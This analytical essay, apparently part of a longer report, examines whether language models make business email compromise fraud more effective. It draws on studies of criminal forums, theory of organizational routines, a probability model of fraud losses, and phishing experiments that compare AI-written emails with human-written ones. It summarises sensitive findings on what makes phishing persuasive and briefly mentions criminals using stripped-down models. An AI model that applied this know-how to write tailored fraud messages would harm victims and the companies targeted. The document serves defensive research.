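Fraud reports to the FBI that mention AI account for only a small share of reported losses, but victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. Several groups of researchers have therefore studied the forums where offenders talk to each other. If language models had transformed fraud, we would expect to see some sign of it there.

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related terms in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them. They later extended the data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

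The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Experienced programmers saved some time with it, while beginners got more use out of the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Early in 2026 many members took up Anthropic's Claude for ordinary coding, but a common complaint was that they had finished a project with AI and couldn't make money from it. The researchers think that technical skill was never the main obstacle, because most cybercrime already runs on materials that someone else made. The harder work is administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. The researchers saw almost no discussion of AI agents for these tasks and no market for such services.

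Their findings on fraud, however, support the skeptics less. The researchers list writing approach emails and frauds that deceive people directly among the areas AI has disrupted most. One forum member who sold intimate content under a false identity described replying with a cloned voice to win people's trust, and sometimes making a deepfake video call. Discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud was mostly speculation, but the researchers say their data reveal little directly about corporate fraud, which more professional groups seem to carry out. The lack of posts about AI-assisted BEC is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

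Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, got somewhat closer to such groups, because some of the 21 forums they studied admit members only by invitation or after vetting. An AI-assisted search returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, most of which they discarded as irrelevant. They coded the remaining 163 conversations by hand and judged that 32 percent showed high technical expertise and 40 percent showed low expertise.

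Many of the conversations were about getting ordinary chatbots to help with crime. Others advertised or reviewed 27 AI products made for criminals, some of which members dismissed as scams or as mainstream models with the restrictions removed. About 18 percent dealt mainly with worries, including doubts that AI was useful and fear that AI companies would pass information to the police. The researchers concluded that criminal use was still experimental in the first half of 2025 and that only a small core had real expertise.

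Members did see more potential in fraud than in malicious software. They discussed rehearsing a deception with a chatbot and using call-center assistants that would suggest arguments to a human caller in real time. One seller offered an automated caller that could phone victims in several languages. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont says that AI will probably help scammers sooner than malware writers. If he is right, the poor quality of AI-written malware is weak evidence that AI adds little to BEC.

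These attitudes have also been changing. In *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, the security company Sophos revisited the forums from its 2023 study a year later and found that many criminals were still skeptical, though attitudes had shifted slightly. By 2026, Hughes and colleagues described AI coding help as the new normal. The forums therefore support the view that adoption was slow, but not that it has stopped.

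The most direct evidence on laundering comes from Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, from February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They searched these for 32 expressions connected with AI, such as product names and "deepfake". Only 0.30 percent of the posts and comments contained one, and 62 percent of those were in the hacking community. The laundering community had five mentions among more than 11,000 posts and comments, the first in February 2025.

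Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud, with a median of four comments against two or three for the other stages. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that this may be because cashing out is complicated and mistakes are expensive, or because a small community is more talkative. The first explanation would fit the claim that moving the money is the hard part.

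The 0.30 percent share of AI mentions may understate AI use, because it covers nearly five years before ChatGPT existed and a word search misses anyone who uses AI without mentioning it. A person who gets a chatbot to write a job offer for mules, for example, has no reason to say so on Dread. The researchers can't tell whether the low numbers at the later stages reflect a real limit, a delay or secrecy. If AI becomes important in the practical work of fraud, they would expect to see it first in laundering.

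Secrecy is a problem for all of these studies. Dupont and colleagues point out that capable offenders may keep valuable methods to themselves to protect their advantage and avoid the police. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods have usually spread in the past, once somebody started selling a tool or a guide, and they would expect to have seen more of that by now if AI were making a large difference. This argument is fair for ordinary forum users, who have to buy or borrow most methods, but less convincing for a gang that has its own mules and mailboxes and nothing to gain from selling its technique. An AI company that monitors the use of its own models, as Anthropic does, has a better chance of finding people who don't post on forums.

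## The case that a company's own routines decide the outcome

On the third view, a fraudulent request succeeds when it fits a company routine in which a message alone can move money. Whether a person or a language model wrote the message matters much less. People who expect AI to increase this fraud and people who doubt it both concentrate instead on the criminal, and on what a message costs or how much stolen money can get through.

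Suppose two manufacturers receive the same forged email about a supplier's new bank account. At the first, a clerk who believes the email can enter the new number. At the second, the accounting software blocks the change until another employee has called the supplier on a number already on file and recorded the answer. Better writing might help the criminal at the first company, but not at the second, where nobody relies on the email. Baltimore had a written rule similar to the second company's, but its staff accepted changes the way the first company's clerk does. The third view therefore has to account for what employees do as well as what the rules require.

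Research on organizational routines offers an argument that a company's own routines decide whether a fraud succeeds. Most of the researchers were studying how organizations coordinate work, set prices or change over time, rather than fraud, so applying their ideas to a change of bank details takes some inference.

### The rule and the practice

*Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind, which they would describe if a new colleague asked how the company updates a supplier's details. The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. A written policy is separate from both and may match neither. An auditor who read only Baltimore's policy would have thought the city well protected, because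 the missing verification showed only in what the staff did.

Feldman and Pentland argued that routines, which earlier writers had treated as a source of inertia, also change as people perform them. Suppose that on a busy Friday a payables clerk can't reach a supplier by phone to confirm a new account number and enters it anyway. Nothing goes wrong, because nearly all such requests are genuine. If one request in 500 is forged and the clerk handles 100 a year, the clerk could skip every call and still receive a forgery only about once in five years. By then the whole office may understand "verify the change" to mean "make sure the form is complete", although nobody decided to drop the callback.

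This is a plausible explanation of how a control fades, but it doesn't predict that a control will fade, because the same theory would fit an office whose staff became more careful with practice.

### Acting without deliberating

Even a clerk who knows the rule may not stop to think about it. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) describe routines as interlocking sequences in which one person's action triggers another's. They argue that each person stores their part in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. To test this, they had pairs of people carry out a task together in a laboratory. The pairs developed interlocking patterns of action with the main characteristics of organizational routines, and their behavior suggested that each person had stored their part in procedural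 memory.

Routines make work fast and reliable, but people sometimes follow them automatically in situations where they don't belong. In accounts payable, a completed bank-details form prompts a clerk to update the supplier record. A forged form can prompt the same update because the clerk may never consider whether the request is genuine.

If that is right, asking staff to call "if anything seems odd" is a poor safeguard, because it depends on the deliberation that habit removes. Requiring a callback on every change is more likely to work, because with repetition the call can become automatic too. But a laboratory task is very different from work in a payables office, where a colleague could lose their job or a supplier could lose patience over a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that work is done by habit.

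Research on deceptive email also supports this case. In *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility* (2016), Vishwanath, Harrison and Ng argued that earlier work put too much weight on faulty reasoning and too little on people's email habits. Their model tries to explain when a reader becomes suspicious. According to the University at Buffalo's *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016), the model's factors are email habits, snap judgments by rule of thumb, careful examination of the content, and beliefs about how risky online behavior is.

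Most training addresses only the careful examination of emails. Vishwanath and colleagues cite evidence that people soon return to their usual email habits, which erodes the effect of training. An earlier University at Buffalo announcement, *Focusing on user habits key to preventing email phishing* (2015), says that this sometimes takes only hours and that spear phishing works 17 to 35 percent of the time even on trained people.

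A larger study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), complicates the argument about habit. It analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a training page. Employees who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who had not.

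Repeat clicking may be a habit, or some people may be consistently more likely to click because of their technical skill or the pressures of their job. After adjusting for such lasting differences and for earlier behavior, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the training after it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. The raw gap is 10.8 points, so their conclusion is more convincing if the true effect is near the low end of their range.

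The result counts against the idea that each mistake makes the next one much more likely. It is less of a problem for Vishwanath, since an employee's email habits would be one of those lasting differences. A job that involves opening invoices from strangers all day would be another.

### A truce between departments

An employee who has doubts might keep quiet for reasons other than habit. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter suggested that a routine is also a truce. People in an organization have conflicting interests, and a routine settles what each can expect from the others. They then avoid unusual behavior that might reopen the conflict. Nelson and Winter gave the idea only about five pages, but it applies naturally to payments.

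Purchasing staff want suppliers paid on time, while finance staff want to avoid paying the wrong party. They may settle into a routine where purchasing forwards the supplier's paperwork and accounts payable processes it with few questions. A clerk who insists on calling the supplier delays the payment and may seem to accuse a colleague in purchasing of carelessness. If a criminal impersonates an executive, the employee would have to question a superior's right to give the order. In both cases, the criminal benefits from an existing reluctance to question requests.

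*When Truces Collapse*, a long-term study of how prices are set, provides some field evidence for the general idea. It found that sales and marketing staff kept separate views of the market and worked together well enough while price changes were small, but major changes exposed their disagreements over information and interests. If payables offices behave similarly, a forged change of bank details has the advantage of looking minor, because the debt, the amount and the supplier's name stay the same. A demand for a large unplanned payment is more likely to start an argument, which would probably lead somebody to check.

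One person's job can also contain conflicting demands. *An application of cyberpsychology in business email compromise* (2020) argues that pressure to make profits can lead employees to put performance ahead of compliance and take shortcuts. It recommends phone verification and a rule that several employees must process large transactions. The paper bases its argument on earlier literature and does not measure how often employees break such rules under pressure.

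Criminals seem to adjust to these arrangements. Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) covers nearly 800,000 email attacks on the security company's customers in the second half of 2025. At small organizations, 43 percent of the BEC messages that impersonated a named person inside the organization posed as an executive, compared with 7 percent at the largest organizations. The rest posed as ordinary colleagues.

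Abnormal AI explains that the head of a small firm might well write to the finance staff directly, and that a single person there often approves payments. At a large company such a message would be strange, and several people usually have to approve. That fits the third view, but a simpler explanation is that large companies have far more ordinary employees to impersonate. The figures also count attempts, so we can't use them to tell which routines fail.

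### How well the message fits the job

*User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) is the study that comes closest to linking work routines and deception. It covers a unit of about 70 people who handled finance, administration and technical programs at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government research agency. Between 2012 and 2015, NIST sent the unit 12 simulated phishing emails. Click rates ranged from 1.6 to 49.3 percent, and managers could not explain why years of practice had not brought them close to zero.

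In 2016 the researchers ran three more exercises and surveyed people on why they had or had not clicked. A fake unpaid invoice that appeared to come from a colleague got 15 of 73 people (20.5 percent) to open its attachment. A fake voicemail notice fooled 11.6 percent and a fake order confirmation 9.1 percent. The groups were small, so the differences could partly be chance, but the survey answers are still informative.

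People who opened the invoice mostly gave reasons related to their work. One wrote, "I pay invoices so I was wondering what invoice this was". Others had recently dealt with a real unpaid bill, or with someone new in accounts payable. They worried about the consequences of ignoring the message, such as missing a payment on a contract. People who didn't open it worried about viruses instead. Many of them didn't handle invoices, so they were suspicious from the start. Several looked up the sender in the staff directory and found no such person.

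About a third of the unit worked closely with invoices. If all 15 people who opened the attachment came from that third, more than half of that group opened it. The survey was anonymous, though, so nobody knows the group's real rate. People also gave their reasons after learning that they had passed or failed a test, and only 10 of the 15 answered.

Greene and colleagues concluded that people read an email's details in the context of their own work. People whose jobs matched the email's story noticed the details that supported it, while others noticed the mistakes. This partly explains why a spelling error does so little to protect a clerk whose job fits the story.

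Three of the same researchers turned the idea into a rating in *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019), which uses two measures to score how hard a simulated phishing email is to detect. The first is the number of cues in the message. Up to 8 counts as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. The second, premise alignment, is how well the story fits the recipients' responsibilities and workplace. For a finance department, a message about a late payment has high alignment, while an invitation to submit a biotechnology paper has low alignment.

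A lookup table combines the two. Few cues and high alignment make an email very difficult to detect, while many cues and low alignment put it in the easiest category. The researchers gave alignment more influence, so that a message with high alignment is at least moderately difficult however many cues it contains. They applied the scale to seven exercises at NIST:

| Subject of the simulated email | Recipients | Cues | Premise alignment | Difficulty | Click rate |
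|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement, supposedly from the director | About 70 | 7 | High | Very difficult | 49.3% |
| Visits to restricted websites | About 70 | 14 | High | Very difficult | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 73 | 8 | High | Very difficult | 20.5% |
| New voicemail | 69 | 11 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 11.6% |
| Valentine's card | 4,977 | 13 | Low | Moderately to least difficult | 11.0% |
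| Order confirmation | 66 | 18 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 9.1% |
| Security token | 5,024 | 12 | Medium | Moderately difficult | 8.7% |

The most useful comparison is between the website warning and the Valentine's card, which had almost the same number of cues. The warning matched a real policy at the agency, and its click rate was four times the card's. This suggests that a believable story matters more than having few cues. But the warning also threatened disciplinary action, and it went to one small unit while the card went to the whole staff.

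The seven exercises are a weak test of the scale because Steves and colleagues assigned the alignment ratings themselves and used the click rates to set the boundary between "few" and "some" cues. Besides mistakes, the cue count also includes urgency, threats and imitation of a business process, which may persuade some readers and alert others.

Later studies tested the scale on other people. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, found that its scores closely matched click rates at a university. In the largest test, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) worked with an American financial technology company and randomly assigned its employees to a lecture with a quiz, the same lecture with interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study then received one of 19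 simulated phishing emails.

Click rates rose from 7.0 percent for easy emails to 8.7 percent for medium and 15.0 percent for hard ones. Overall, 10.5 percent of trained employees and 9.8 percent of untrained employees clicked, which was not a significant difference. Training may have helped against the hardest emails, but that result is uncertain because the untrained group had only 462 people. Difficulty explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who clicked. A message that fits the recipient's job improves the criminal's chances, but most people did not click even on the hard ones.

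The study can't separate the effects of an email's fit with the recipient's work and its polish, because the hard-to-detect emails had both high alignment and few cues. AI can improve both fit and polish. A language model removes spelling mistakes, and the research tool built by Heiding and colleagues produced accurate profiles of most of its targets for a few cents each. Rozema and Davis doubt that the scale will remain useful for AI-written phishing, because these messages lack the usual flaws.

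The research on fit therefore only partly supports the third view. It shows that an employee's job strongly influences whether a message is believable, but a criminal with a model and some information about the company can tailor the message to that job. The argument that the company's procedures decide the outcome has to rest on what happens after an employee believes the message.

### Four probabilities

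The chance that a single fraudulent request causes a lasting loss can be written as a product:

P(loss) = P(arrives) × P(believed) × P(check fails) × P(not recovered)

P(arrives) is the chance that the request gets past email filters and reaches an employee. P(believed) is the chance that the employee then believes it is genuine. P(check fails) is the chance that the company's procedures don't stop a request that an employee believes. P(not recovered) is the chance that the company can't get the money back once it has paid.

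In an invented example, every request arrives and no money ever comes back, so the first and last terms are both 1. An employee believes one request in ten when a person writes it and two in ten when AI does. One company has no check, while another has a check that stops nine believed requests out of ten. The chance of a loss from each request is then:

| | No check | Check stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
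| Without AI | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| With AI | 0.2 | 0.02 |

On these numbers, AI doubles the risk in both columns, but a check cuts it by a factor of ten. A company with a check therefore has a risk of 0.02 when it faces AI-written requests, a fifth of the 0.1 that a company without a check has when it faces human-written ones.

The result depends on the numbers, of course, and on how many requests arrive. If AI also lets criminals send five times as many, the company with the check can expect 0.1 losses for every request that it would have received before. That is exactly the risk of the company with no check and no AI. More generally, let m be the factor by which AI multiplies the number of requests, b the factor by which it multiplies belief, and f the share of believed requests that the check misses. Introducing the check more than makes up for AI as long as

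m × b × f < 1

If language models double the share of fraudulent requests that employees believe, but a new check misses only one in ten of those, fewer frauds succeed than before as long as the number of requests grows less than fivefold. If the check misses only one in a hundred, the number can grow up to fiftyfold. This is the best argument for working on the check, since a company can improve its own procedures but can't control what criminals send.

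### When belief weakens the check

The main weakness of the argument is that the calculation assumed the check works equally well against both kinds of request. People tend to skip checks on requests they believe, so the terms in the calculation are not independent.

A check can fail because nobody carries it out or because someone does and still misses the fraud. If s is the chance that the employee skips the check and e the chance that a completed check misses the fraud, then

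P(check fails) = s + (1 − s) × e

Suppose a completed callback always exposes the fraud, so e is zero, and that employees skip one call in ten. The check then stops nine requests in ten, as before. Now suppose AI makes the requests so convincing that employees skip half the calls. The risk rises from 0.02 to 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the company is no safer than one with no check before AI. (Cloned voices might raise e as well, if they allow a criminal to pass the call.)

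The answers collected at NIST suggest that this is a real concern. The people who looked up the supposed colleague in the directory already had doubts, while those who found the invoice plausible reported no such checking. After the exercise, three participants called the researchers to make sure the survey invitation wasn't another test, saying they had just been caught. These employees could verify a message once something had made them suspicious.

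A hijacked mailbox raises the first three terms because the criminal writes from a real account and can answer any emailed query. Abnormal AI found that messages from hijacked internal accounts made up 23.2 percent of BEC at its largest customers, compared with 0.24 percent at small ones. A hijacked mailbox can also raise the last term, because a company that doesn't doubt a payment will be slow to ask the bank to recall it.

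Dual approval, in which two people must separately authorize a payment or a change of bank details, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Baltimore's two approvals did not stop the fraud. If each person would miss a forgery three times in ten, and their judgments were independent, both would miss it about one time in eleven. But if the second person relies on the first, or finds the same message equally convincing, the rate stays near three in ten.

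The third view is much stronger for some checks than for others. If staff call a supplier only when they have doubts, a more convincing message makes them less likely to call, so AI can matter a great deal. A convincing message matters much less when the software rejects any new account number until someone who never saw the request has called the supplier. Someone still has to keep the contact number accurate and refuse exceptions, even to a person who appears to be the chief executive.

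## Whether AI-written requests deceive employees more often

The earlier calculation assumed that AI doubles the share of employees who believe a forged request, but that figure was invented. Experiments give some idea of the real one. In most, researchers send employees or volunteers simulated phishing emails, some written by people and some by language models, and count who clicks the link. Clicking is only a rough sign of belief, and in BEC several steps still separate a click from a payment.

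### Where the 54 percent comes from

The best-known result comes from Heiding and colleagues, who also based their estimate of a 50-fold gain in profit on it. They recruited 101 people with flyers and emails around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". They then assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of email:

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
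|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down until email programs accepted it | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI, then checked and edited by a person | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The increase from 12 to 54 percent is the difference between generic and tailored emails. The human experts also reached 54 percent, so the increase doesn't measure what AI adds to a skilled writer's success. AI's advantage over the experts was that it required less labor.

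Even the tie with the experts is uncertain, because with about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could differ by as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. The expert result also includes the emails with the badly formatted link, which drew surprisingly many clicks. Of the 13 people who received the expert email as intended, only 5 clicked.

The study's conditions somewhat favored the AI. Participants had agreed to receive emails and had stated their university and field of work, which helped the tool find the right person. A criminal writing to a payables clerk usually has neither advantage.

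On the other hand, the models date from 2024. The researchers judged that 71 percent of the AI's emails needed no changes, up from 25 percent in their 2023 experiment. In that earlier experiment, published as *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44 percent, while emails that people wrote using a psychological method reached 79 percent. If the trend has continued, AI might now outperform the experts.

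### How the figure became a Microsoft statistic

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) states that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click rates of 54 percent, against 12 percent for standard attempts, "a 4.5x increase". The endnote cites *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the preprint of the same experiment. The comparison therefore comes from 52 volunteers, not from attacks that Microsoft observed on its customers.

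It is easy to miss that the 54 percent figure does not come from Microsoft's own monitoring, because most of the numbers around it in the report do. A Microsoft summary displays it as a headline figure beside the company's count of automated attempts to create accounts. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones* applied the result to the public at large.

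The wording has since become stronger. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) says that when criminals build AI into phishing, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", compared with roughly 12 percent for traditional campaigns. The identical pair of numbers suggests that this is the old experiment again and not a new observation. Researchers have picked it up as well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of work on AI-written phishing, list it among industry findings about phishing operations. (INTERPOL's 4.5-fold figure for the profitability of AI-enhanced fraud is unrelated.)

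### The same request from a professional and from GPT-4

In a much larger test on real employees, described in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 9,129 staff and student workers at a large American university. Lateral phishing means phishing from a hijacked account inside the same organization, so the emails bypassed the filters and appeared to come from internal addresses.

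The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and a communications professional, and each wrote three emails. One appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. Another invited people to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and the third was a job offer from an unfamiliar colleague. Each employee received one email, and the researchers recorded who clicked the link and who then entered login details on the page it opened.

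| Email | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered login details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Professional | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Professional | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Professional | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
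| All three | Professional | 4,652 | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All three | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but its t-value of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. A bigger problem is that each writer produced only one text per story. Thousands of people read the emails, but the study compares AI and human writing in only three pairs of emails, and GPT-4 may have found a good phrase about the eclipse by chance.

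The researchers also edited the professional's emails slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personal detail. The comparison is therefore a fair test of wording, but it leaves out the skill of deciding what to ask for and whom to impersonate, which may be where an experienced fraudster does best.

The story in the email mattered far more than who wrote it. Employees were more than four times as likely to click on a supervisor's request as on a job offer, whoever the writer was. Among the 34 people who entered login details and later filled in a questionnaire, the internal address was the strongest reason for trusting the email, averaging 4.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.43 for urgency. This fits the view that a hijacked mailbox helps a criminal more than better writing does.

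Staff who handle money were no more careful than anyone else. Of 202 people in finance jobs, 12.9 percent clicked and 5.4 percent entered login details, compared with 11.5 and 5.1 percent of all employees. In human resources and payroll, 6 of 42 people clicked and one entered login details. But none of the emails concerned an invoice or a bank account, so the figures are weak evidence of how these employees handle requests in their own line of work.

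### From tailoring to the company to tailoring to the person

Bethany and colleagues inserted names but otherwise sent everyone in a group the same text. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, used public information to tailor AI-written emails to particular organizations. In tests on employees of three organizations, they compared these emails with conventional phishing and with emails that hide the link in a QR code. The AI-written emails came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the results appeared.

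A later paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), gives the number of participants in that experiment as 36,699. It reports click rates above 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies. It also reports that the AI emails sometimes outperformed the traditional ones, though the result varied among organizations that received similar treatment.

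Czybik and colleagues tailored emails to individuals in a study of 7,741 employees at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The study was part of the university's regular security training. Starting from an email address alone, their software searched the web for information about the person, had language models summarize it, and wrote a message to match. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents.

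For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise manually wrote an email to each of 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing per email. Other employees received one of two generic emails, either a human-written one about a password or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 24 | 24.2% |
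| Tailored by AI | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 65 | 3.7% |

Here the AI did much worse than the human expert. Only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived, so the expert's true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above 10 percent.

Czybik and colleagues emphasize the other comparison, in which AI-tailored emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. This comparison probably overstates the effect of tailoring, because only people with some public information online could receive a tailored email, while 3,731 of the 4,331 people who got a generic one had none. The two groups may differ in how they use email, in their jobs, or in whether they still work at the organization.

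The experiment contains a fairer comparison, because the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information available about them. They divided these people into three groups by how much there was. The AI-written generic email drew clicks from 7.6, 7.2 and 5.6 percent of recipients in the three groups, an average of 6.8 percent. The human-written one drew clicks from 3.3, 6.1 and 5.3 percent, an average of 4.9 percent. Among people with public information, AI tailoring therefore raised the click rate to about one and a half times that of the AI-written generic email and twice that of the human-written one. Each group's rate for a generic email is based on only about 100 people, so the averages are rough.

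The AI's tailored emails did not work better on people with more information online. People with the most material online clicked on 6.3 percent of them, half the rate of those with the least. The researchers found that the models paraphrased more and mentioned fewer concrete details when given a long profile. People with more material online may also be warier in general, although click rates on the generic emails did not differ significantly between the groups.

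To imitate a criminal who wants to avoid detection by AI companies, the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics card. They also had to tell all staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming. For both reasons they regard the AI's rate of 10 percent as a lower bound, which seems right. They describe the human rate of 24.2 percent as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. This is much harder to accept, because a strong model could write a better email than one a person wrote in two minutes.

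### How much detail helps

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the personal details in *Engineered Persuasion*, published in September. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Each person supplied their workplace, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails at four levels of detail, ranging from the workplace alone to everything they had supplied.

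Participants knew that all the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Each added level of detail raised the rating by only 2.4 points but raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 percent. Over the three steps from the least to the most detailed email, the odds roughly double. If 10 percent of people would open the link in the least detailed email, about 19 percent would open it in the most detailed one.

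Participants said what they would do, and the researchers don't treat these answers as click rates. The study also had no human-written email for comparison. Participants' explanations are more useful. Details that matched their role and routine made an email believable, while wrong or vague details, or a request through an unusual channel, made them suspicious. The fake invoice at NIST had similarly worked on people whose jobs involved invoices.

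The most detailed emails used information that outsiders can't easily find, such as who works with whom on what. A criminal who has hijacked a mailbox can read it there. The result therefore applies more to an attacker with stolen correspondence than to one who searches the web.

Among people who would not open the link, more detail made them less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it, though many still chose to investigate. This is a mixed result for a company, because an employee who investigates may call the supplier, but one who deletes a forged request without reporting it leaves colleagues without a warning.

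### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments arises because they compared AI emails with different alternatives. Each value in the table is the click rate of the AI emails divided by that of the alternative in the same experiment, so 1 means no difference.

| Experiment | Compared with a skilled person | Compared with generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 1.0 | 4.7 |
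| Bethany and colleagues | 1.1 | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 0.4 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

AI-written emails have at best matched those of skilled human writers, but they have succeeded between one and a half and nearly five times as often as generic emails. The gain from AI therefore depends on what the criminal was doing before. A gang that already wrote careful emails to each target would save time but would not fool a larger share of people. Most business email compromise (BEC) still begins with a generic line, though, and using AI to tailor those emails could raise their success rate considerably.

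If clicks are a fair guide to belief, these ratios can serve as estimates of b, the growth in belief, in the earlier condition m × b × f < 1. With a check that misses one believed request in ten, the number of requests could grow almost sevenfold before the condition fails if b is 1.5, but could only about double if b is 4.7.

The quality of the human writing also varied. Heiding's experts wrote a single email for an audience they knew well, while the researcher in Braunschweig had seven minutes per person. Bethany's professional was good at communication but did not choose the story. None of them was a criminal with years of experience in payment fraud, so these experiments did not compare AI with the people who now commit it.

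The results also depend on the model. Bethany and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which human-written phishing emails deceived more people than GPT-3's did. In later tests, GPT-4 matched a professional and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched phishing experts. The small models tested in Braunschweig don't fit this trend, but they were weaker than the best available. All of these tests used older models, and it's reasonable to expect today's to do at least as well.

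Finally, click rates differ widely between settings, whatever the email. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) reports marked differences between industries over three years of simulated phishing at 36 organizations, with more than 68,000 delivered emails. Volunteers who expect emails from a research project will click more than staff whose employer has just warned them. The difference between Heiding's 54 percent and Czybik's 10 percent therefore doesn't show that AI phishing has become less effective. Ratios within one experiment are safer to compare, though they can still change with the setting.

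### Calls and video meetings

All of these experiments tested written messages, so they didn't measure how well employees recognize a cloned voice or a deepfake video. The results don't carry over to live calls, because an employee can reread an email, look up its sender and reply later, but a caller expects an immediate answer. Employees also judge a voice by comparing it with their memory of the real person.

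An informative test for payment fraud would need live conversation, real and cloned speakers in the same series of calls, and listeners who know the person being imitated. It would also have to count how often employees refuse genuine executives, because a clerk who distrusts every call would catch every fake. Most importantly, the listeners should not know what the test is about. Heiding and colleagues point out that people are more attentive when asked directly whether an email looks suspicious than during an ordinary day's work. Telling participants to listen for synthetic speech would probably also make them more attentive, so the test would overstate how well people recognize it.

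### From a click to a payment

Bethany and colleagues came closest to measuring deception beyond the click. About 44 percent of the people who clicked entered their login details, and the share was almost the same for GPT-4's emails as for the professional's. It varied much more by story, from 23 percent for the job offer to 50 percent for the supervisor's request. Click rates can therefore be a poor guide even to how many people enter their login details, especially when comparing different kinds of request.

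Stolen login details are useful for BEC because they can open a mailbox. But the criminal needs only one mailbox in the right department, and at these rates AI hardly changes the chance of getting it. If a criminal wrote to 100 employees who acted independently, at least one would enter login details 99.2 percent of the time with the professional's emails and 99.6 percent of the time with GPT-4's. Greater persuasiveness matters more when only two or three people are worth deceiving, as in a small payables office.

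None of these experiments asked an employee to change a supplier's bank details or pay an invoice. The NIST test with a fake invoice was the most similar, but it measured only whether people opened an attachment. Changing bank details takes longer than clicking, usually involves a form and sometimes a colleague, and gives the employee several chances to become suspicious. The effect of AI could therefore be smaller than in the click experiments, or it could be larger if a model answers every question well and so removes the doubts that would have stopped the change.

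An experiment on invoice redirection would have to follow the request through the company. With management's agreement, researchers could send payables staff a simulated request to change a supplier's account, in a system that blocks any real payment to the new account. Some staff would receive a template, some a request written by an experienced person and some a request written by a current model. Whoever wrote the request would also answer any replies. The researchers would then record whether the employee questioned the request, called the supplier to verify it and entered the new account, and whether the second approver approved the change.

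Researchers should also vary the procedure. In some offices staff would decide for themselves when to call, and in others the software would refuse the change without a callback. Comparing the two would show whether a more convincing request makes people skip the check, which can't be learned from click rates.

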